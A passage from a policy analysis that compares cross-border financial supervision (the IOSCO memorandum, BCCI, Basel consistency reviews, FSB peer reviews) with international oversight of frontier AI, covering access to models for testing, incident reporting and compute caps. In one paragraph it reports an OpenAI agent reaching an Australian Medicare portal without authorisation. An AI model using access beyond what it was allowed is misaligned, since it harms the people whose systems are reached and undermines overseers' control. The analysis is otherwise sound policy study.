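4. Three committee chairs take the decision. An applicant that disagrees can ask IOSCO's board to review it.

The teams assess legal authority, mostly by reading laws. A regulator with excellent statutes and hardly any investigators could presumably pass.

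Suppose the Spanish regulator notices that someone bought shares in a company days before a takeover, using a broker in Singapore. It sends the Monetary Authority of Singapore a standard form that describes the suspected offence and the records it wants. The Singaporean authority uses its own powers to get the records from the broker, without Spanish officials entering the broker's office. It then sends the records to the Spanish regulator, which may use them to enforce securities law but must otherwise keep them confidential.

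The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation* (2022). IOSCO counted 131 in its work programme for 2026, and in May 2026 it welcomed Belize as the newest signatory (Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026)). Signatories exchanged information 6,359 times in 2024, up from 526 in 2006, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024*. These figures do not show how quickly or fully regulators answered, but few regulators would keep sending thousands of requests a year if the replies were useless.

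A signatory may still refuse. IOSCO's *Text of the EMMoU*, the enhanced version of the memorandum, gives four grounds:

- Answering would break the law in the country that receives the request.
- That country has already started criminal proceedings over the same facts and people, or has already punished them on the same charges, and the new case would only duplicate this.
- The request does not follow the memorandum's own rules.
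- Refusal is in the public or national interest.

The last ground could cover nearly anything a government cares about. Signatories limit their use of it because each wants answers to its own requests. A signatory can also complain to a monitoring group, made up of all the signatories, that another has become unwilling or unable to help. The three chairs can then press that regulator to comply or end its participation. Since October 2024, a compliance handbook has set time limits for handling these cases.

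Regulators that lack the necessary powers can go on a separate list, Appendix B, if they commit to seeking new laws. By applying, they learn which legal provisions are obstacles, and they can take this information to their legislature. Six ordinary members were on the list at the end of 2024.

In 2013 IOSCO also began to penalise members that had not signed. Under a resolution, it stopped them from nominating candidates for leadership posts, asked those already in such posts to step down, and suspended them from its policy committees. They lost their voting rights last, in September 2014, according to DerivSource. Around the time of the resolution, 97 of 125 eligible members had signed (Markets Media). By the end of 2024, 130 of 157 had. The penalties probably helped, though a regulator that wanted foreign evidence for its own cases had a reason to sign anyway.

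Regulators have been slower to sign IOSCO's enhanced memorandum, which was introduced in 2017 and demands more of them. It requires signatories to have powers to obtain auditors' working papers, compel witnesses to attend and help freeze assets, according to IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions*. It had 30 signatories after three more joined in May 2025 (Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU For Greater CrossBorder Assistance* (2025)).

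Most AI institutes would fail IOSCO's first question because they cannot demand records. But IOSCO accepts applicants that get records through another government body. Under the same rule, South Korea's institute might qualify through the science ministry, and CAISI might qualify if the Commerce Department or the FTC agreed to use its powers at CAISI's request. The EU AI Office could apply in its own name. For the other institutes, an AI version of Appendix B would at least show exactly which laws they lack.

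### Home and host authorities

The memorandum suits investigations, where a regulator already suspects something and knows whom to ask. Bank supervisors need a steadier flow of information to notice trouble before it spreads. They divide the work between the home authority, which supervises the whole banking group, and host authorities, which supervise its operations in their own countries.

For a large international bank, these authorities meet in a supervisory college. The home authority normally chairs it, presents its view of the group's risks and hears from the hosts about local problems. Members may also plan examinations together. The G20 called for colleges for all major cross-border financial firms after the 2008 crisis. A college has no power over the bank, so each member has to act under its own law. It may have an inner circle that receives more information than the other members.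 This disadvantages a small country where the bank's local branch holds a large share of all deposits, because the home authority may regard that branch as a minor part of the group.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972 by the Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi, operated in about 70 countries but had no real home country. Its holding company was in Luxembourg and had two main banks under it, one incorporated in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Its managers ran the group largely from London. Until 1987 different accounting firms audited the two banks, so managers could move bad loans and fictitious deposits between them without either auditor seeing both sides.

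Luxembourg was formally the home supervisor of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), but nearly all of the bank's business was elsewhere and Luxembourg's small staff could not follow it. The Bank of England supervised the British branches and was reluctant to take responsibility for the whole group. In 1988 supervisors from Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland formed a college for BCCI, which others joined later. The college helped them share information, but it also let each of them treat the group as a shared responsibility. BCCI's American business pleaded guilty to money laundering in 1990, but the bank stayed open. In March 1991 the Bank of England ordered a full report from the auditors, Price Waterhouse, who described massive fraud. Authorities in several countries shut the bank down together on 5 July.

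The closure shows that supervisors can act together quickly once one of them has the evidence. Getting that evidence took years because nobody had both the duty and the means to examine the whole group.

The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards for international banks. A home authority capable of supervising the entire group should oversee each bank and have the right to gather information from its foreign offices. A bank should get permission from both home and host authorities before it opens abroad. If the host considers the home authority inadequate, it can restrict the bank or keep it out. The United States had already passed a law in 1991 that made supervision of the whole group a normal condition for foreign banks to open branches. To prevent arrangements like BCCI's, a 1995 European directive required a bank to have its head office in the same country as its registered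 office.

The power to exclude foreign banks did the most to change incentives, because a country with weak supervision risked its banks' foreign business. AI has no equivalent, and other countries use models from the United States, home to most of the leading developers, without first deciding whether American supervision is good enough. A developer could also split a training run between data centres in two countries. If each centre performed 6 × 10^25 operations, each authority would see a run below a cap of 10^26, although the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. A college of supervisors for each large developer could catch this if one authority were required to add up the figures.

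### From joint tests to withheld models

The American and British institutes have the closest thing to a working home–host relationship in AI. On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding under which the institutes would share information about models, carry out at least one joint test and explore staff exchanges.

The institutes then jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with access that both companies gave voluntarily. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the institutes published their findings in November and December 2024, after the models had come out. This went further than the network's joint exercises on already public models, because two governments had examined unreleased products and compared their findings, and the host did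 not have to rely on the home authority's summary.

In 2026 the American government showed how easily it could stop regulators sharing findings across borders. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after officials learned of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including employees of American AI companies, and Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. The European Commission objected that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so similar controls could also apply to a British official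 on loan to an American agency.

The controls were temporary, but in August the British Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and gave access only to approved American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing* reported that this was the first time the UK institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

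Three weeks later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. The request became public as the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*). A senior American official said that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The White House wanted time to secure American systems before partners received the models (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

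That is a reasonable motive if a model can find weaknesses in government networks. But the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Either American testers had seen Astra first, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

It is also unclear how far the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presented it as the cause, whereas Mint wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. Anthropic declined to comment on the Politico report. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* described the companies as choosing between keeping the British testers away and risking annoying the White House. Anthropic knew from the export controls in June how the White House could respond.

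The Trump administration reversed the request in October. The Telegraph broke the story on 11 October, Rozen reported for Reuters. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. He credited weeks of talks with the American government and the developers, some of them at a gathering hosted by King Charles. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV Profit.

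The minister was right to be cautious, because access still rests on voluntary agreements. British lobbying worked this time, but Britain is a close ally and has the best-funded testing institute in the world. Kenya, which is also in the institute network, would have had much less to offer.

A memorandum modelled on IOSCO's would not have prevented any of this, because Washington could have refused by citing its national interest and, after the June directive, its own law. But it would have had to give its refusal to another authority, and the British could have raised repeated refusals with the other signatories. Instead, a White House office spoke privately to two companies, and the public learned of it from anonymous sources.

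### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

Information can also arrive too late even when no government is blocking it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. Narayan later cited an incident in which an OpenAI agent reached information on an Australian government website without authorisation (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

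A system based on requests would not have helped, because Australia did not know there was anything to ask about. IOSCO's memorandum also covers unsolicited assistance, where a regulator passes on information it thinks a colleague abroad will need. In 2024 the screening group wrote a guide to doing this well. An AI agreement would need a firmer rule, such as requiring the home authority to notify any affected country within 72 hours of learning about an incident.

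Even under that rule, the deadline starts only when the home authority knows. Much of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI itself had noticed. Host countries can close part of the gap themselves. Britain plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The bill's effect will depend on which companies it covers, and a foreign developer with few staff in Britain may be hard to reach.

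### Why a model is harder to share than a bank record

If a foreign supervisor leaks a bank's records, customers lose some privacy and the bank may lose business, but the records don't let anyone reproduce the bank. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the product itself. Someone who has them and enough chips can run the model without the developer and train away its safeguards, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

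Authorities rarely need a model's weights, since they can test the model on the developer's own computers. But they need to exchange results, and the most useful results are often the most dangerous to share. Attackers as well as defenders can use a report that a model can break into a certain kind of network. A full description of a jailbreak lets other people use it. Shared test questions can also leak into training data.

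Privacy law is another obstacle, because logs of what a model did can contain users' conversations. European securities regulators faced the same problem and needed a separate arrangement with foreign counterparts for transferring personal data. By the end of 2024, 63 IOSCO members had signed it.

The simplest remedy is to share less. To check compliance with a compute cap, a foreign authority might need only the total number of operations, the dates and a signed statement that the home authority had checked the records. This protects secrets well, but the foreign authority has to trust the home authority's work. Visiting testers could see more without taking anything away, if the host let them in.

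Close allies can also share findings through intelligence channels. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to improve their information-sharing on AI, using channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports where appropriate. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The alliance's other members are the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Its channels can carry material that an ordinary regulator could not send by email, but they exclude most of the institute network, including Japan and the European Union.

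### Sharing with a rival

China and Russia joined the Basel Committee in 2009, when it expanded after the financial crisis. Chinese and American supervisors still meet there, even when relations between their governments are bad. China's securities regulator signed the IOSCO memorandum in 2007. China is not in the institute network, so testers from the two countries with the leading developers have no comparable place to meet regularly.

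Membership does not guarantee that information keeps flowing. The Basel Committee's data on Russia stop in September 2021, five months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia can no longer attend meetings. The other members lost a regular source of information on Russian banks while many of them were imposing sanctions. An international body with its own staff can sometimes keep them on site. Since September 2022, the IAEA has kept experts at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces occupy.

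After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would have a separate channel for AI incidents and would hold regular talks, with another exchange due by November. Such a channel can help prevent misunderstandings, for example if one country's AI agents accidentally break into the other's systems. But checking compliance with a limit requires routine evidence from inside companies, even when nothing has gone wrong, and neither government has offered that.

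A dispute over auditors suggests how regulators might come to share findings across borders. For years, Chinese authorities would not let American inspectors see the working papers of Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York, partly because the papers might contain state secrets. China had signed the IOSCO memorandum, but that did not resolve the dispute. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually remove the companies from American exchanges if inspectors were still denied access. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading the papers. That December the American audit regulator announced that it had received complete access for the first time.

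Officials could inspect training records in much the same way, at an agreed place and without taking copies home. But China gave access to the audit papers because its companies wanted to keep their American listings. The nearest equivalent in AI is access to advanced American chips, and Washington has so far used its control over them mainly to slow Chinese developers rather than to gain the right to inspect them.

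## Reviewing each other's rules: the Basel Committee's programme

A country that accepts another's word that a developer has kept to a limit needs to know that both have written the same limit into law. Bank supervisors have checked each other's rules for this kind of consistency since 2012, when the Basel Committee set up its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). Officials from several countries compare another member's banking rules with the Basel standards and publish a grade. They have given poor grades to the most powerful members. But they grade only the rules, so a country that enforces its rules badly can still get a good grade.

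### How a review works

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a process that takes 12 to 14 months.

| Months before publication | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 to 12 | The Committee's secretariat gives the country a self-assessment to complete |
| 12 to 9 | The secretary general chooses a team leader |
| 9 to 6 | The secretariat picks the reviewers, the leader and the country agree on the scope, and the country hands in its self-assessment |
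| 6 to 4 | The reviewers compare the rules with the standard and send the country their questions |
| 4 to 3 | The country supplies more data, and the reviewers draft a report with grades |
| 3 to 2.5 | The country comments on the draft and has its last chance to change its rules |
| 2.5 to 1.5 | A separate team checks the draft |
| 1 to 0 | The Committee approves and publishes the report |

Along with its self-assessment, the country explains which of its legal instruments bind banks. Reviewers can accept a guideline as well as a statute if it is public, banks and supervisors treat it as binding, and a court would probably uphold it.

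The reviewers come from other members' staff. A review of capital rules usually has six reviewers and a leader, who is often a member of the Committee. The leader and the country agree on a scoping note, which lists the standards under review and the banks the team will use to measure the effect of any fault. Together, these banks should normally hold at least 60% of the assets of all the country's banks subject to the standard.

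Two reviewers cover each part of the rules. One reads the domestic text line by line and lists everything that is not clearly compliant. The other removes from that list any differences in wording that would not matter in practice. The country then receives the remaining points, with questions and requests for data. Reviewers may also meet banks without the country's officials present, so they do not have to rely entirely on the authorities' account.

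For each fault, the team works out how much it changes the ratios that the sample banks report. Suppose a bank has €50 million of capital and €500 million of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10%. Under the Basel text, the bank would have had to count another €25 million of risk-weighted assets, and its ratio would have been about 9.5%. The fault therefore raises the reported ratio by about half a percentage point. Where there are no usable data, reviewers rely on judgement. They also consider whether a fault that is harmless today could become serious within three years. Stricter rules elsewhere do not offset a fault, so a country cannot make up for a loophole for derivatives by requiring extra capital for mortgages.

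The country sees the draft grades before the cut-off date, about three months before publication. If it corrects a fault by the cut-off, the fault does not count against its grade, although the report lists the correction. A country that needs longer can ask for a delay, normally of no more than three months. The Committee allows this because it wants the rules changed, and a government has the most reason to act when it has seen a bad grade that nobody else has seen.

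A review team of three or four people, independent of both the country and the reviewers, then checks whether the grades fit the findings and match earlier reports. The full Committee meets to approve the report by consensus. The country under review may speak at the meeting but has no part in the decision. If the other members cannot agree, the report records minority views in footnotes. The published version includes the country's reply.

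Each component of the standard gets one of four grades, and so do the rules as a whole:

| Grade | Combined effect of the faults on financial stability or fair competition between countries |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None, or there are no faults |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest component grade. Until October 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The Basel Committee said it renamed the grade for clarity, but the new name also makes the same finding sound milder.

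Later review teams re-examine the serious faults. Until then, a country must report to the secretariat only if it amends its rules, and it can then ask for a better grade.

### The European Union's bad grade

On 5 December 2014 the Basel Committee published reviews of the European Union and the United States. Its EU review, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), covered the nine EU countries that then had seats on the Committee, including the United Kingdom. Mark Zelmer, a Canadian supervisor, led six experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. The team measured the effect of each fault on 20 banks, which held 61% of the nine countries' banking assets and included all 14 EU banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system.

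The reviewers graded eight of the 14 components compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. Overall they found the EU materially non-compliant, the second-lowest grade. The main faults were:

| Component | Grade | Main fault | How far it flattered the sample banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on derivatives | Non-compliant | No capital against one kind of loss on trades with many customers | Severely for five banks |
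| Lending, under banks' own models | Materially non-compliant | Banks could leave government debt out of their models | Significantly for four banks, moderately for one |
| | | Discount for loans to small businesses | Significantly for three banks, almost severely for two |
| Lending, under the standardised approach | Largely compliant | The same discount | Moderately for about six banks, somewhat more for two |
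| | | Low weights for part of a large mortgage | Moderately for five banks |
| Definition of capital | Largely compliant | Lenient treatment of stakes in insurers | Moderately for two banks |
| Securitisation (loans repackaged as securities) | Largely compliant | Low weights for securities without a credit rating | Potentially material |
| Market risk, under the standardised approach | Largely compliant | Low charges for currencies that move together | Moderately for one bank, somewhat more for another |

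The derivatives fault did the most damage. A bank's derivative contract with a customer loses value if the customer starts to look less likely to pay, even if it never defaults. Basel III made banks hold capital against such losses, but EU law exempted trades with pension funds, many public bodies and nearly all non-financial companies. The reviewers understood that the European Parliament wanted to spare companies and pension funds the cost and to avoid disturbing the market for government debt. They objected that the exemption gave these customers a reason to deal with EU banks. It had also divided EU supervisors. Some made their banks hold extra capital to compensate, while others thought EU law restricted them from doing so.

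The discount for loans to small businesses was simpler. EU law multiplied the capital requirement for these loans by 0.7619, so loans that would have needed €8 million of capital needed only €6.1 million. The EU authorities called this a response to local economic conditions and planned to review it by 2017.

Government debt mattered because banks held so much of it. Under the Basel rules, a bank that used its own models for lending was expected to use them for nearly everything, and these models typically gave government debt a small positive risk weight. EU law let the bank permanently use the standardised approach for this debt instead, under which its weight was often zero. Government debt treated this way, permanently or temporarily, made up 9% of the sample banks' total exposures.

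Zelmer's team never saw figures for individual banks. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, ran the calculations and supplied summaries, and the reviewers accepted the quality of the data in good faith. Foreign reviewers of an AI law would probably depend on the national authority in the same way. But summaries would protect AI companies less well, because a country may have only one or two developers near a compute cap, and any figure about them would identify them.

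### What the EU did about it

In its reply, the EU praised the reviewers' rigour and accepted most of their estimates. It acknowledged the derivatives fault but saw little reason to change the law before the Committee revised that part of the standard, which it was about to do. The EU planned guidelines by 2018 to limit the exemption for government debt, the only fault on the report's list that it intended to correct.

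The EU rejected other findings outright. EU law split a mortgage into a part worth up to 80% of the property's value, with a risk weight of 35%, and a remainder with a risk weight of 100%. The reviewers thought the bank had to treat the loan as a whole, because otherwise the bank itself was funding the safety margin. The EU replied that the first part was equally well protected whoever lent the rest.

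The dispute over insurers concerned timing. The European Commission had drafted its rule in June 2011. That December the Committee published a stricter reading of the standard as an answer to a frequently asked question, and the reviewers judged the EU's rule against that reading. The current handbook is closer to the EU's position, since reviewers may use such answers to interpret an unclear standard but cannot find fault with a rule on the basis of an answer alone. AI authorities would often face the same problem, because guidance on how to count training compute will need frequent updates, and a country should know which version it has to match.

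The Commission also stressed that all 20 banks held more capital than the required minimum, according to Mondaq's *The Basel Committee Assesses the EU Implementation of the Basel Capital Framework*. This was reassuring about those banks, but the reviewers were assessing the rules, and future banks might make more use of the loopholes.

Fixing the main faults required new legislation, as the rating agency Fitch warned in The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). The legislators who had created the exemptions would have had to remove them, and they mostly kept them. In 2019 the EU extended the small-business discount to larger loans. Its 2024 banking law, which brought in most of the final Basel rules, kept both the discount and the derivatives exemption. The Committee, however, changed its position on mortgages. Its 2017 standard allows countries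 to split a loan, though at 55% of the property's value rather than 80%.

So a bad grade published by foreign regulators did not persuade legislators to remove exemptions they had chosen deliberately. If a parliament exempted a favoured developer from a compute cap, a review could expose the exemption and estimate its effect, but other governments would need another way to get it removed.

### The American review

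The United States did better. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* rated seven of the country's 13 components compliant, four largely compliant and two, securitisation and the standardised approach to market risk, materially non-compliant. American regulators could not copy the Basel text on securitisation, which relied on credit ratings, because a 2010 law required them to stop using ratings in their rules.

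Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* noted that the United States was largely compliant overall and that every other member reviewed by then was compliant. Yet 22 of the 30 banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system were based in the EU and the United States, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). Most of these banks were therefore subject to rules with known faults.

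Calling the EU a "laggard" was a little harsh. It had a larger share of compliant components than the United States, and it applied the Basel rules to all of its roughly 8,000 banks, many of them small local lenders. The reviewers noted this wide coverage but gave no credit for it. Under the current handbook's guidance on overall grades, neither side could normally have received a higher grade, because each was already graded one step above its worst component. The EU's derivatives exemption may therefore explain the gap between the two overall grades.

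### Faults found and corrected

The trade publication Risk.net reported 98 faults in members' rules in *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*. It said that members had dealt with most of them, though some were slow to act, and that the Committee had identified 32 "material findings".

Grades alone understate how much the programme has changed countries' rules, because a country that corrects its mistakes before the cut-off date can get the same grade as one that never made them. Even the EU dealt with several of the reviewers' first findings during the review.

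The programme has also kept going, which is an achievement given that it depends on borrowed staff. The Committee reviewed members' capital rules between 2012 and 2016. By the end of 2025 it had also covered two standards on liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to pay out cash when depositors want it, and one on large loans to single borrowers. The United Kingdom, previously covered by the EU's reports, received its first separate ones in December 2025, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). Russia was last reviewed in 2016.

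In October 2026 the Basel Committee published its first reports on the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total exposures without weighting them for risk. The reports covered Australia, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others. Reports on China, the EU, Indonesia and the United States should follow in the second quarter of 2027.

The final capital rules, which the Committee completed between 2017 and 2020, will take much longer. The Basel Committee plans to publish its reports in this order:

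| Members | Expected report on the final capital rules |
|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Late 2026 |
| Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Late 2027 |
| Saudi Arabia | Spring 2028 |
| Australia, Canada, Indonesia, United Kingdom | Late 2028 |
| European Union, Switzerland, United States | Spring 2029 |
| Argentina, Brazil, China, India | Late 2029 |
| Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye | Spring 2030 |

The United States will thus face review more than eleven years after the Committee published most of the standard, and six years after the deadline for applying it. Some of this delay is justified because reviewers cannot grade a rule that a country has not finished writing. To discourage members from delaying their rules to avoid review, the handbook gives any member without a complete set of final rules on 1 January 2028 the lowest grade until it publishes them. The United States could therefore put off a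 detailed review for a while by leaving its rules unfinished, but it would receive a worse grade than it did in 2014.

A schedule like this would be too slow for frontier AI, because developers replace their leading models within months. But the handbook also allows one team to review several countries at once, or to look at a single provision. For the leverage ratio, a leader and four reviewers typically cover several members together. AI authorities could likewise check how every member's law handles one question, such as which stages of training count towards a cap, and repeat the check whenever the rule changed.

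### Whether colleagues grade gently

There are reasons to suspect that reviewers go easy on each other. Officials who grade a foreign colleague's rules know that the colleague's country may provide the reviewers for their own. The Committee approves reports by consensus, so a reviewer with a harsh opinion has to persuade many people who would rather avoid a dispute. The grades also look suspiciously high, since by the end of 2014 every member reviewed except the EU and the United States had the top one.

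But reviewers may also have reasons to be strict. Banks compete across borders, and a supervisor whose own banks follow a costly rule does not want foreign rivals to escape it. An official from the American OCC helped to assess the EU, and one from the Federal Reserve sat on the team that checked the draft, while the United States was itself under review. Anyone who thinks the EU's grade was too harsh could blame this rivalry, although the assessment's leader and five of its six experts came from outside the United States.

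The EU and the United States received the worst grades of any members reviewed by then, even though banks in the nine EU countries held about 45% of the world's banking assets. This counts against the idea that reviewers defer to power. The reviewers also required the authorities to show that a fault was harmless.

Some cooperative banks had marketed their shares as redeemable, although capital of the highest quality is supposed to stay in the bank. The reviewers recorded this as a fault but left it out of the grade, because the Committee had never said exactly how much flexibility such banks could have. That seems fair to the EU, and it also shows that unclear standards limit how strict reviewers can be.

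The record suggests that members give way on details but resist changing provisions that their legislators care about. This seems to be a bigger weakness in the programme than lenient grading, since members can correct faults before the cut-off date, which plausibly explains the many top grades. A network of AI authorities should expect the same pattern, and the members that host the leading developers would have the most to defend.

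### Silicon Valley Bank and the limits of the programme

Reviewers look at the rules for internationally active banks. The Basel standards do not define that term precisely, so national regulators have considerable discretion over which banks to include. Reviewers do not verify that banks follow the rules in practice, and the handbook says that the programme's purpose is not to judge how effective supervision is.

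Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with about $209 billion of assets, fell outside most of what such a review would examine. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, it had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on the bonds it meant to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity. These losses did not reduce its reported capital. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

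The Basel liquidity standards address this kind of danger, but American regulators had exempted banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size and type from them. The bank's examiners had also let known weaknesses persist.

Four months later, in July 2023, the Committee published two reviews of American rules. One covered the net stable funding ratio, a liquidity standard that requires banks to fund long-term assets with money that is unlikely to leave quickly. Such a review compares the text of the rules for the largest banks with the Basel standard. Depositors could not have learned anything about Silicon Valley Bank or its examiners from even a perfect grade, because the rule did not apply to the bank and the reviewers do not assess examiners.

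Another limit is that reviewers take the standard as given. They had graded Switzerland's capital rules compliant in 2013, but Credit Suisse needed a rescue in March 2023, the month Silicon Valley Bank failed. Shortly before customers lost confidence in it, Credit Suisse had reported a capital ratio well above its minimum. The standard may ask for too little even when a country copies it faithfully and a bank meets it.

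Both limits would apply to frontier AI. If a cap covered only developers above a certain revenue, as some duties in California do, a review could find a country fully compliant while a small company with rich backers trained the most dangerous model there. And if the agreed cap were too high to prevent harm, every country that copied it exactly could still get the top grade.

### Reviewing a law that caps training compute

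This kind of review would still be one of the easiest parts of the Basel system to copy, because laws are public and reviewers can read them without security clearance or access to a model or its weights. Officials from rival powers already do this work together. The team that checked the draft on the EU included an official from China's banking regulator as well as the one from the Federal Reserve.

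China would be difficult to review because only public instruments count under the handbook, and Chinese officials sometimes steer companies through private meetings. If Beijing enforced a limit that way, reviewers could not give it credit, even if the companies obeyed. Most members of the institute network have no law that sets a limit, so there would be nothing to review.

Suppose a group of countries had agreed to cap training runs at 10^26 operations, counting every stage of training, and some of them had passed laws to enforce the cap. Reviewers find that one country's law leaves out training on material generated by another model. They ask the national authority to recalculate recent runs under the agreed definition. One developer had reported 9 × 10^25 operations, below the cap, but the full count is 1.3 × 10^26. Because the exemption let a run exceed the agreed cap, the country can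 either remove it before the review's cut-off date or accept a worse grade.

The reviewers would have to adapt the materiality test for AI. A sample covering 60% of banking assets is enough for banks, because a fault that affects only the rest is unlikely to threaten the whole system. With AI, a single developer outside the sample might train the model that does the harm. There are few developers near the frontier, so the authority could include all of them.

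A review like this would catch loopholes that companies could otherwise use legally, and it would do so before anyone had to accuse a company of wrongdoing. It would not detect a second model that the same developer had trained in secret and left out of its reports. The reviewers would read the same law and receive the same figures from the national authority, so they would award the same grade.

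## Reviewing each other's supervision: the FSB, IOSCO and the IMF

A national authority's ability to notice a secretly trained model depends on its staff, its powers and how it uses them. Some reviews in finance assess these and whether supervision works. The FSB sends officials from other member countries, and the IMF sends its own assessors. Switzerland had been through both kinds of review before Credit Suisse, its second-largest bank, failed in March 2023.

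### How the FSB reviews a member

FSB members accept periodic peer reviews as a condition of membership. The FSB's handbook for reviewers (2017) describes two kinds. A country review covers one or two topics in a single member, and often checks what the country has done about earlier IMF recommendations. A thematic review covers one topic across all members. The FSB planned about three country reviews a year, enough to reach each member roughly every eight years.

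A country team usually has three to five people, including the senior official who leads it. Other members and international bodies lend the experts, and each expert's employer pays the costs. Each person on the team should expect five or six weeks of work over six to nine months. Even a team of five would therefore put in about 30 weeks at most, less than one bank examiner works in a year.

Most of the evidence comes from the authorities under review, which have two months to answer a questionnaire. The review team can also ask for laws, supervisory guidance and self-assessments, and it makes a short visit, during which it may meet banks only if the country agrees. Reviewers who need confidential data about a company must sign a secrecy agreement. The national authority collects the data for them, and in some countries it needs the company's consent to share the data.

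Reviewers depend heavily on the account given by the authority under review. Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, complained in October 2026 that the FSB and the Basel Committee had "relied unquestioningly on incomplete reports" about Silicon Valley Bank, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. She presumably meant the Fed's review under Barr, whose approach to supervision she does not share. But her concern about evidence is fair, because a foreign reviewer has few ways to find out what a national report left out.

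A committee of FSB members discusses the draft with the country present, and the plenary approves it. The handbook defines consensus so that no single country can block a report that a clear majority supports. A country can ask the plenary to remove highly market-sensitive information before publication, but political awkwardness alone is not grounds for removing a finding.

One or two years later, the country sends a short note on its progress. If it has done too little, the FSB can write to it, discuss the matter in the plenary or publish its concerns.

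### One topic across many countries

The FSB's handbook rules out grades, but a thematic review can still show which countries fall short. In October 2026 the FSB published one on emergency public funding, which lets a failing bank keep paying its customers while the authorities restructure or sell it. Fewer than half of the jurisdictions had arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to use, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*. Of 19 jurisdictions, only the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Hong Kong fully complied, according to Dünya's *FSB'den 19 ülkeye uyarı*. The FSB gave no grades, but Wood (2026), in *Q&A*, an interview with its secretary general, listed China and the EU among the jurisdictions with a "failing grade".

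IOSCO also reviews one topic across many securities regulators. In 2012 it recommended rules to reduce the risk of runs on money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which many investors treat like bank accounts. It then published peer reviews of how members had applied the rules, and in 2020 it compared the nine countries that had the largest funds. Crane Data, which tracks these funds, quoted the FSB's conclusion that adoption was well advanced. Yet in March 2020 investors pulled so much money from these funds that central banks had to step in. IOSCO had mainly checked whether countries had adopted its recommendations, so its reviews were closer to the Basel Committee's reviews of rules than to a test of supervision.

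### Assessors who are not peers

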